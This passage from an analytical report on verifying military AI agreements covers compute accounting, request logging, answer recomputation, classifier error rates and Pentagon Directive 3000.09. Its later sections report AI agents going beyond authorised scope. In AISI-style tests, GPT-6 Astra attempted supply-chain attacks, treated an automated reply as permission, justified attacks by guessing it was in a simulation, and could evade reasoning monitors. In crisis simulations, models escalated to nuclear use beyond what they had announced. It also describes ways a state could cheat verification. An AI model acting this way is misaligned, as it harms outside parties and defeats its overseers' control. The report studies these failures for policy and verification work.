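A partial discrepancy is harder to interpret. Suppose the owner declares only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the monitors confirm all of it. At 40 per cent use, that work accounts for about 77 per cent of the available chip-hours, which leaves the equivalent of 2,300 chips unexplained for a month. Those chips might have been training a secret model. But if the engineers achieved only 31 per cent use, the declared work would account for every hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that use ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the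 skill of the programmers. Monitors could offer to help an honest owner reach the 40 per cent use that the monitors assumed. They could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

Small gaps in monitoring at many sites can together hide a large violation. If monitors could not account for 5 per cent of the work at each of twenty such sites, a state could in principle use that unexplained share to do 10^25 FLOP in a month, though it would again have to train one model efficiently across many sites.

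### Re-running part of the work

A declaration could give the right figure for total computing but misstate what it was used for. For example, a state might say it spent a month training on weather data when it used radar images. To check, monitors would repeat part of the declared training on machines they trust.

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Suppose a month's run on 10,000 chips has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints. The monitors pick ten intervals at random, rerun each from its starting checkpoint with the declared code and data, and check whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint. This takes 1 per cent of the original computation, or 100 chips for a month.

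Neither side would trust the other's machines to do the monitoring. The proposed solution is a small trusted computing cluster that the monitors supply and operate inside a room that the monitored state controls. The monitors know that nobody has tampered with the chips, while the state checks everything that leaves the room and can limit it to a yes or a no. Harack and colleagues likewise propose a data centre that both sides have verified, and purpose-built monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres.

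Checking ten random intervals would expose a declaration that was false throughout, but would usually miss one that joined the records of two different runs. Only the interval at the join would be false, and ten checks out of 1,000 would find it 1 per cent of the time. Monitors would therefore also need tests that take little enough computing to run on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. A state might also write code that only appears to train, and copies in finished weights during the re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists further checks against such tricks, including a verifiably random starting point and a random order for the data. Researchers have tried these checks in only a few experiments, and someone may invent an attack that gets past them all.

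A successful re-run of the training also does not show what the model is for. If the data were aerial photographs with objects labelled 1, 2 and 3, the training would reproduce perfectly whether label 2 meant a bus or a rocket launcher. Monitors would have to examine the images, or run a program to examine them, to find out what the model had learned to detect.

### Five seconds for one request

A model with 100 billion parameters, another name for its weights, performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, that it reads or writes. A long request and its answer might total 10,000 tokens, or about fifteen pages. Together they need

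2 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

One chip running at 40 per cent of its peak would need five seconds to process such a request. The training run in the earlier example takes as much computation as five billion of these requests.

Heavy military use could therefore go undetected because it falls within the margin of error. If 100,000 people, about the number who now use Maven, each made 20 such requests a day for a month, they would need about 116 of the site's 10,000 chips. A 5 per cent accounting error would leave the use of 500 chips unexplained, more than four times as many.

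Even a perfect count of compute would not help much, because a request to "find vehicles of this type in this area" requires the same number of operations whether it comes from a traffic office or a strike team. Counting compute can reveal that somebody trained a large model, but monitors need the text of the requests to learn what anyone told the model to do.

Keeping the text would be cheap. A request of ten thousand tokens of ordinary prose takes up about 40 kilobytes, so five billion requests would fit in 200 terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* prices a two-terabyte drive at 90 dollars, so the drives would cost 9,000 dollars, although images would need much more space. Monitors would also re-run a sample of requests to confirm that the declared model gave the logged answers. For this, the owner would have to record the random numbers behind each answer and the other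 requests the chips processed in the same batch, and both sides would have to round numbers in the same way. Checking 300 requests would take 25 minutes of one chip's time.

As with attack records, however, a sample of 300 requests with no violations would show only that violations probably make up less than 1 per cent of the total, which could still mean almost 50 million of the five billion requests. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, monitors would need a sample of about three million with no violations. Six chips could re-run that many in a month. Deciding whether each request broke the rule would be harder, because monitors often could not tell from the text what the user wanted the answer for.

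### The secrecy of request logs

A log of a military staff's requests to an AI system would be very valuable to an enemy, because it would show which areas the staff is searching, what it does not know and which attacks it is considering. Some AI companies already offer a service that stores no requests, and an armed force would have stronger reasons than most customers to want one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to reduce the exposure of logged data. The customer, rather than the data centre, could keep the log, encrypt it and delete it after a few days if the checks found nothing wrong. Monitors could hold only hashes and use them to choose which requests the customer must produce. Altmann's scheme for attack records divides the evidence in much the same way, but it would let a state wait perhaps a year before handing over sensitive data. By then, a log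 kept for only a few days would be gone. A military agreement would have to choose between long storage, which gives spies more time to steal the data, and early inspection, which might reveal a planned attack before it happens.

Another suggestion would let customers with small amounts of data assert that they had complied without proving it. This makes sense for a rule on mass deployment, since thousands of small customers would have to conspire to break the rule. It would leave a serious gap in a rule on military instructions, because a targeting cell of twenty people would count as a small customer.

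If the program that reads the log reports a possible violation, the RAND report suggests that the monitors first ask the state for clarification, then investigate more closely and inspect the code directly. In an extreme case, they could demand that some or all of the state's AI computers stop work during the inquiry. The report mentions the high economic costs of this. A pause could also lead to deaths if an army uses those computers to track enemy missiles, and an adversary might raise a false suspicion to force a pause.

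### Confining the monitoring to military AI

Monitoring every large data centre would affect hospitals, banks and universities as well as armies. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, propose monitoring only the compute used for military systems. They acknowledge that monitoring general-purpose AI is contentious because it might harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness, and concentrate power. A narrower system could avoid many of these problems. Participating states would build tamper-resistant equipment to measure this military compute, and a treaty might then limit the amount.

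The proposal depends on a hypothesis that Fujimoto and Benz have not yet tested. They suspect that the amount of compute predicts particular risks better for military systems than for AI in general, and they call for experiments on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The hypothesis is plausible for planning, where larger models have tended to be more capable. It looks weaker for target recognition, because a drone with a small model that can recognise a propane tank may be as dangerous to people nearby as one with a large model.

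The way armed forces now obtain large models causes a further problem. A company trains a general model for civilian customers, and the armed forces adapt it. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so adapting a 100-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens of military text would need

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

Eight chips could do this in just over five hours. If the company had used 10^25 FLOP to train the original model, the military share of the total compute would be six millionths. A limit that counted only military compute would leave out nearly all the computation that made the model capable. Counting the original training too would bring civilian data centres back into the scheme.

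### Telling military from civilian work on shared chips

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. They concede that distinguishing civilian from military applications is technically difficult, and they describe no method for doing so when both run on the same chips.

A traffic office and a military strike team might both rent time on the same image-recognition model in a commercial data centre. If they submit the same photograph with the same request, the chips perform the same calculation. The code, weights, number of operations and power use all match, so no sensor measuring them could distinguish the two jobs, however accurate. The jobs would differ only in which account paid, which network carried the request, and what happened to the answer.

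The account is the easiest of these to check. A rule that counted every job for a defence ministry as military would fit the definition. But it would cover the ministry's payroll and weather forecasts, and miss an intelligence agency that runs its own strikes or a contractor that buys computing time in its own name. A government could also evade the limit by opening an account for a transport ministry.

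Physically separating chips into small groups would make monitoring easier. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. A request and its answer, at 10,000 tokens in total, take up 40 kilobytes. If each parameter needs two bytes, a full set of updates for a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, five million times as much. A slow outside connection therefore lets a group answer questions but keeps it from joining a large training run, and inspectors can check the connection's speed without reading any data. A treaty could require all military AI work to be done on such groups. The limit would not prevent adaptation, though, because 128 chips could do the 6 × 10^19 operations in the earlier example in about twenty minutes without sending anything outside.

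Even with military and civilian chips separated, monitors would have to examine what the civilian chips do to know that no military work takes place on them. Monitoring only military AI could therefore show that the declared military chips stayed within their limit, but not that the limit applied to all military work. It might still be useful where military work is difficult to move to civilian chips. According to Mazol, the Pentagon cannot train on classified data in commercial data centres, so monitors could expect its most sensitive training to take place at dedicated sites.

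### Classified sites

At those dedicated sites, monitors would know that the work was military but would find it harder to get in. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. They think monitors could verify computing despite this secrecy, mainly by using equipment that checks the work without revealing it. They expect this equipment to take years to develop, so their approach does not help with an agreement that governments want soon.

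Scher and Thiergart's substitute, human inspection, is least acceptable at a classified site. An inspector who counts chips there may also see who works in the building, which networks it connects to and how well it is guarded. According to the RAND report, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although that information could have helped an attacker. A country might similarly be able to declare the location of a fixed data centre on its territory. But declaring the position of the containerised computers that the Pentagon wants close to its troops would reveal where the troops are. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, but it often isn't possible for computers that serve a front line.

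As a partial measure, states could agree to declare how many chips their classified sites hold, let monitors follow each chip from the factory to the site gate, and install bandwidth limits before delivery. Monitors would then know the most computing each site could do in a month. A ceiling of 10,000 chips would help them check a ban on training runs of 10^26 FLOP, because a site that size would need ten months to complete one. It would not help them check a rule on instructions, since the same chips could answer five billion requests in one month.

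### Small models and models that already exist

Training the model on a weapon may not require a large data centre. Suppose engineers train a small vision model on 500,000 images, show it each image 100 times, and use 10^11 operations each time. Training would take 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or about three and a half hours on one chip at 40 per cent use. The month-long training run in the earlier example used enough computation to train two million models of that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* excludes such work from its scope and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The trained model then runs on the weapon's own computer, far from any tap or meter.

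Monitors could lower the threshold to a single chip, but they would then have to watch university laboratories and gaming computers. RAND's researchers think that chip security features and network taps might one day track small uses of the most advanced models, if those models never leave monitored hardware. They do not expect staff reports or power sensors to do so reliably. For a drone's target-recognition model, inspections of the weapon and records of its attacks remain more promising sources of evidence.

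Monitors may be unable to check how a state trained its large models before the rule took effect, because their sensors were not yet in place to measure the computation and the developer may have deleted the checkpoints and data needed to re-run the training. The state could declare these models on the rule's first day and give the monitors a hash of each. After that, any model running at a declared site would need either a hash on that list or a monitored training history. Adapting a model would change its hash, so each adapted version would need its own declaration.

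This register would work only for models that the state chose to declare. At one byte per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model fits in 100 gigabytes, less than many memory cards hold, and a state could keep a copy for years without using any chips. Scher and Thiergart stress that monitoring a model in use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre. That could work for a future model if the security is in place before training ends. For an older model, inspectors cannot prove that no other copies exist, and a handful of undeclared chips would be enough to run one.

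## Measured tests: checking instructions and whether systems keep to them

A register of declared models helps monitors only if they can check that a logged answer came from one of those models responding to the logged request. Researchers have begun to measure how well a verifier can do this. They have also measured how often classifiers that flag or block forbidden requests make mistakes, and how often a model goes beyond an authorized task. Most of the experiments used general language models, simulated settings and public tasks, so the results apply only partly to weapons.

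### Recomputing an answer

The simplest check is to run the logged request again and see whether the answer is the same. On ordinary equipment it often isn't, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one request 1,000 times on a large model, always taking the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers.

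Their own method allows for rounding and looks for anything larger. At each step a language model scores every token it might produce next. The software adds random noise to the scores, so that answers vary, and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, and a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. For each token in the answer, the verifier computes

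d = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₛ + T·gₛ)

where s is the token the supplier reported, v is the token the verifier would have picked, ℓ is a token's score and g is its noise. T, the temperature, sets how much the noise counts. If both sides picked the same token, d is zero. If rounding tipped a near-tie, d is tiny. A high average over many tokens means that the supplier probably ran something other than what it declared.

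In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. A rule requiring a perfect match would still reject almost every honest answer. If 98 per cent of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, a 300-token answer would match completely only about once in 400 tries.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Five set-ups kept to the declared settings but used different chips or software. Each of the other four changed one setting: cruder rounding of the model's weights (which makes the model cheaper to run), cruder rounding of its working memory, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the check detected the cruder weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about half a page of text. Detecting the cruder working memory typically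 took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

When honest runs of the largest model came from different kinds of chip, their rounding varied so much that the standard score could not reliably detect the change in temperature. It could when the verifier used the same chips and software as the supplier. One honest program differed from the reference about as much as a degraded model did, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. An inspectorate would also have to decide whether to exclude such cases, with a government insisting that its unusual equipment explained every mismatch, and sometimes the government would be right that nobody had cheated. Some commercial suppliers' versions of the Kimi K2 model matched the reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used other software.

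The method costs the supplier nothing. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, often three to five times faster than a model writes one, so rechecking one answer in a hundred might add about a third of a per cent to the computing bill. In a quicker variant, the supplier also records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which lets the verifier detect the cruder weights from only two tokens. However, the fingerprint cannot prove that the model generated the text, because a supplier could write any text, run it through the declared model and record a valid fingerprint.

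Engineers can also try to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) takes this approach, treating the answer as a fixed function of the model, the chip architecture, the request, the seed and the settings for choosing tokens. Every honest re-run then gives the same answer bit for bit, so the verifier only has to compare two files. Both sides need the same type of chip, which is easier to arrange in a declared data centre than among an army's mixed computers in the field.

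With cryptographic proofs, the verifier would not have to re-run the computation, because the supplier would attach a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each step of a model with 13 billion parameters. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, that comes to about 41 days. *Sable* (2026) describes a newer proof that ties together a commitment to the weights, the request, the answer and the rules for choosing tokens. It also covers the rule for when an answer ends. Otherwise, a supplier could cut off the end of an answer, such as a list of coordinates that an inspector would want to see, and prove the shortened version.

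All of this work assumes that the customer knows what was in the request and that the supplier might cheat. In an armed force, the person who makes the request and the people who run the model are on the same side. They could run a forbidden request, leave it out of the log, and record a harmless one that they ran afterwards. Recomputation would confirm the harmless request and its output. Recomputation therefore depends on separate evidence that the log is complete, such as an account of everything the chips did.

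Karvonen and colleagues' alterations also affected the model's answers in general. If engineers changed only a model's answers about one type of lorry, a random sample of requests might include none about lorries, and the altered model would then match the declared one. Recomputation could be simpler for a drone's vision model, because such models usually involve no random choices. But the inspectors would need the weights and the camera images, which a state has strong reasons to keep secret.

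### How often classifiers are wrong

Even an accurate log has to be reviewed. A large military platform produces too many requests for people to read them all, so a program would have to read them first. OpenAI relies partly on automated classifiers in its contract with the Pentagon.

False alarms become more common as requests become more expert. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes programs that screen a chatbot's traffic for dangerous content. They wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of questions in a standard chemistry test and 26.05 per cent in a harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which the paper takes as a sign that the smaller ones did not understand the harder questions well enough. If so, better models should reduce the problem. A targeting staff would still be a severe test, because most of its lawful requests resemble the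 forbidden ones.

Across 844 trials, *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to deal with biological sequences, some toxins and some benign. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a tool that detects malicious instructions planted by outsiders in material an AI agent reads. The tool could block an item, let it through or refer it to a person.

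| Test | Forbidden items caught | Harmless items caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, refusals | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, refusals | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Planted instructions, counting referrals as catches | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Planted instructions, counting only blocks | 0.80% | 1.51% |

Haiku refused no harmless sequences, but only because it refused almost nothing. Sonnet refused more of the toxins than Opus did, but it also refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Refusals are a rough measure of whether a model recognizes a dangerous sequence, since it may process the sequence and still label it dangerous. When *BioFirewall* scored hazard calls separately, the detection rate changed about tenfold depending on whether refusals counted.

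The last two rows come from one run of the same detector. It blocked almost nothing and referred 68.5 per cent of the traffic to a human reviewer. The rates imply that about seven in ten test items were attacks, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals. But a supplier could truthfully advertise either row, so an agreement that set a maximum error rate would have to specify how to count referrals.

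In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that safeguards were improving but that people could still get past them in every system the institute had tested. A task is also harder to recognise when somebody has split it into parts.

A classifier with 8 billion parameters that read everything going into and out of a model with 100 billion would add only about 8 per cent to the computing required. Human review of the flagged requests is likely to cost much more than the extra computing.

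### Ten forbidden requests in a million

Suppose that users make a million requests, that ten of them are forbidden, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about ten forbidden requests and about 10,000 permitted ones. If p is the share of requests that are forbidden, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

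Dp / [Dp + F(1 − p)]

With these numbers, about 0.1 per cent of flagged requests would be violations, so a reviewer would have to read roughly a thousand to find one.

If 100,000 people made 20 requests a day each, the classifier would raise 20,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 83 people eight hours a day, and all of these reviewers would need clearance to read the military's requests. Some would probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly, just as tired officers may not properly read a program's list of targets.

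The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the flags to be correct. The 1.5 per cent that *Constitutional Classifiers* measured on the easier chemistry questions is 1,500 times higher. Adding a second classifier with the same error rates would leave only about 100 false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But the two would probably make mistakes on many of the same ambiguous requests.

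Monitors could not solve the problem by watching the total number of flags, because the number of false alarms in a million requests would vary by about 100 by chance, and ten more flags would not stand out.

A much larger share of flags is correct when violations are common. If 1 per cent of the million requests were forbidden, half of the flags would be correct, and reviewers would soon notice the pattern. A classifier, like a random sample of attack records, is therefore better at revealing repeated violations than at finding the single order that matters most.

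The same arithmetic applies to target recognition. If a drone's software had these error rates and examined 10,000 lorries, ten of them carrying missiles, it would flag the ten missile carriers and about 100 harmless lorries.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A request can pass every filter and still lead to actions that nobody asked for. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash a very open task, to lead a nuclear-armed state through a crisis. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

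Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

None of this broke a rule, because the game offered nuclear weapons as an option. Payne had also given the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, so the models may partly have been playing a role. With 14 sides per model, a single game changes each percentage by about seven points. The experiment shows how widely behaviour can vary under the same broad instruction, but it cannot be used to predict what a government's advisory software would recommend.

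It also tested whether a model's stated intention is good evidence of what it will do. Announcement and action matched about 70 per cent of the time, but an inspector who judged from routine cases would trust the announcements too much. At low levels of violence, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, 70 per cent of its actions were more violent than it had announced.

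Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a time limit and in all eight games that had a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. He still concludes that a model that looks restrained in an open-ended test needs another test under time pressure. This advice applies readily to military software, which people often use under time pressure.

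Earlier experiments had found broadly similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate, and that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### Crossing a stated boundary

Payne's players had no limit to break, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models that did, in exercises where an AI agent tries to break into a simulated computer network. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. In August it disclosed the more serious problem that agents had taken sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations during a comparison of two simulated networks. AISI had put seven models through 122 runs, giving the agents real internet access so that they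 could download tools. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, then built a safer version of this situation. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so no attack could reach a real target. In every scenario, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and the internet appeared to be available by accident. The researchers switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyber attacks to measure the model's own behaviour.

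GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside software project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would reach everyone who installed the software. The older GPT-5.5 never attempted one, in a smaller set of tests. Nobody had requested the attacks, and the projects were outside the networks listed in the instructions. Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

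Clearer wording made a large difference. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing and added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could plausibly be from about 2 to 20 per cent. This is encouraging for people who draft limits on instructions, but a limit on the use of force would need to prevent nearly all violations.

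A built-in control works differently, because it blocks an action regardless of the model's output. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint between a weapon's navigation software and its firing system would be one example. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the written security rules that programmers give to AI coding agents and found that, on a strict count, only 4.4 per cent had a matching control in the software. An automated count put the share at 16.6 per cent, because it accepted many matches that human reviewers rejected. An inspectorate that automated such an audit could therefore overstate how many of a system's rules are backed by a control.

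The test also produced misleading evidence of human approval. In the same ten scenarios, before the researchers added the sentence, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. No person was there to answer, and a standard automatic message told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. The log of such a run would show a request for permission followed by a reply, which an inspector who only counted approvals could mistake for human control.

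### Ordinary tasks and difficult ones

OpenAI's own results look better. The company says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra received fewer flags for misaligned behaviour overall, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords.

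Both findings can be true because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's claim concerns its alignment evaluations as a whole, while AISI wrote scenarios in which the permitted route had failed and a forbidden one seemed open. If a model committed a serious violation in one out of 2,000 ordinary tasks, a tester who ran 1,000 of them would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

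Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main weakness of their test. Astra often commented on whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes gave its belief that they were artificial as a reason to attack. It was sometimes wrong, and in one case it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63. The researchers argue that leaving the permitted area is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the area is real, but they cannot tell how much the behaviour would change outside a simulation. Military testers would have a similar difficulty if a system could distinguish a training range from a battlefield.

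The reasoning a model writes before acting might give some warning. But Astra's reasoning differed enough from earlier models' that the researchers' tools sometimes missed its remarks about being in a simulation. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade programs that monitor their reasoning when testers instructed them to.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company has since cancelled the model's release because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. AISI has also tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the result in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concerns what the model can do, not whether it follows instructions. With its safeguards off, the model broke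 into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run.

The 29.2 per cent figure is more relevant to military cyber operations, which closely resemble the test, and to AI agents in command software such as Maven than it is to drones. Agents in command software may also work through many steps with access to other programs, although a military network would normally restrict what they can reach. The figure cannot be used to estimate how often a drone would leave its assigned area, because a drone's vision model cannot draw up a plan or open an account on a website, and it typically fails by mistaking one object for another.

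Testers of command software could use the same design, although the number it produced would not apply to their systems. They might tell an agent to find vehicles of a certain type inside one map square, set a deadline and leave the square empty. They could then count how often the agent searched the next square, redirected another unit's drone or put a doubtful lorry on the list. If the permitted square always contained a suitable lorry, the trials would not show what the agent does when it cannot complete the task within its instructions.

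## Official practice: how armed forces review their own AI weapons projects

Armed forces already test and review their own weapons. Their reviewers have security clearances and can see the designs, test failures and war plans that a government would keep from a foreign inspector. In the United States, the main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy whose definitions analysts disputed in 2026. The latest public version, from January 2023, replaced one from 2012.

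The directive sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon.

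The directive's exclusion of cyber capabilities matters more now than it did in 2023. If a military cyber unit used an AI agent like the one Souly and colleagues tested, the directive would not require a review, no matter how many decisions the agent made alone, although other Pentagon rules might. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which leaves out much of the software that finds and ranks targets.

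For the weapons it covers, the directive already regulates one aspect of instructions, how broadly they describe a target. Under its glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which cannot be a general class of targets or a type, such as a particular model of tank. A drone sent to attack six lorries that an officer has selected in a car park is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon. If she tells it to find and attack any lorry of that model, it becomes an autonomous weapon and the stricter procedure applies. This partly answers Just Security's complaint that the limits of a target group are unclear, but it does not settle what a drone may do when the selected group scatters.

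### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
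| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its screens and the training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate condition | A scheme exists to detect changes in surroundings, data and use |
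| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, the officials must also verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop.

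Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at an equivalent milestone. Engineers can therefore do a good deal of research and early design without senior approval. The definition of fielding leaves less room to avoid that approval, because it covers prototypes that troops receive for operational use, though not tests, exercises or experiments.

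Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against objects;
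- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some kinds of jamming.

The second and third exemptions cover defences against targets other than people that must fire faster than people can approve each shot. The first is easier to stretch because it depends on what the Pentagon intends a weapon to do. A drone with the hardware and software to choose its own targets could qualify if all its official modes require an operator to choose them. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and under the directive, the acquisition office must require a written record of why an exemption applies. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

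In cases of "urgent military need", any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not cover the testing duties or each service's separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

### Testing after each change

The testing requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must examine hardware and software, run realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first round of operational testing, they must test further changes to confirm that critical safety features have not been weakened.

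The method depends on what the directive calls operating states. A drone might have one state for searching, one for tracking a selected target and one for returning home. An update could add a state in which the drone attacks after losing its link, or let it go from searching to attacking without an operator's order. Testers are supposed to identify such changes. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's main office for judging whether weapons work in realistic conditions, can order extra tests of each new state, and a new path between states may require testing the whole weapon again. Testers can learn more about a change this way than from a hash, which would change just as completely if someone corrected a spelling mistake.

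Retesting becomes expensive when software is updated often. If a manufacturer changed a drone's software every two weeks and each version needed 1,000 trials, testers would have to run 26,000 trials a year. The directive calls for simulation and other automated tools where feasible, which would make most of those trials cheap, but a simulation is useful only to the extent that it resembles the battlefield.

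A modified weapon also needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is the nearest thing in the directive to continuing control over instructions, because a new target list could be enough to require a review. But the service that owns the weapon first judges whether a difference is substantial. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval only when a service or agency asks, so a service that wrongly considers an update minor may never ask. A series of small updates could also each look harmless but together produce a different weapon, so somebody has to keep comparing the current version with the approved one.

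KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

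Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. GAO also reviewed only ten projects. Even if it had picked them at random, the share of all projects with the same uncertainty could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The tenets are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, said they come from a memo and are not a department instruction. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps to teach the tenets, had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

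A newer rule may make software changes easier to trace. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A reviewer could use those records to check whether an AI agent had rewritten part of a targeting program, but not to learn what anyone later told the program to find.

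### What Congress and the public can learn

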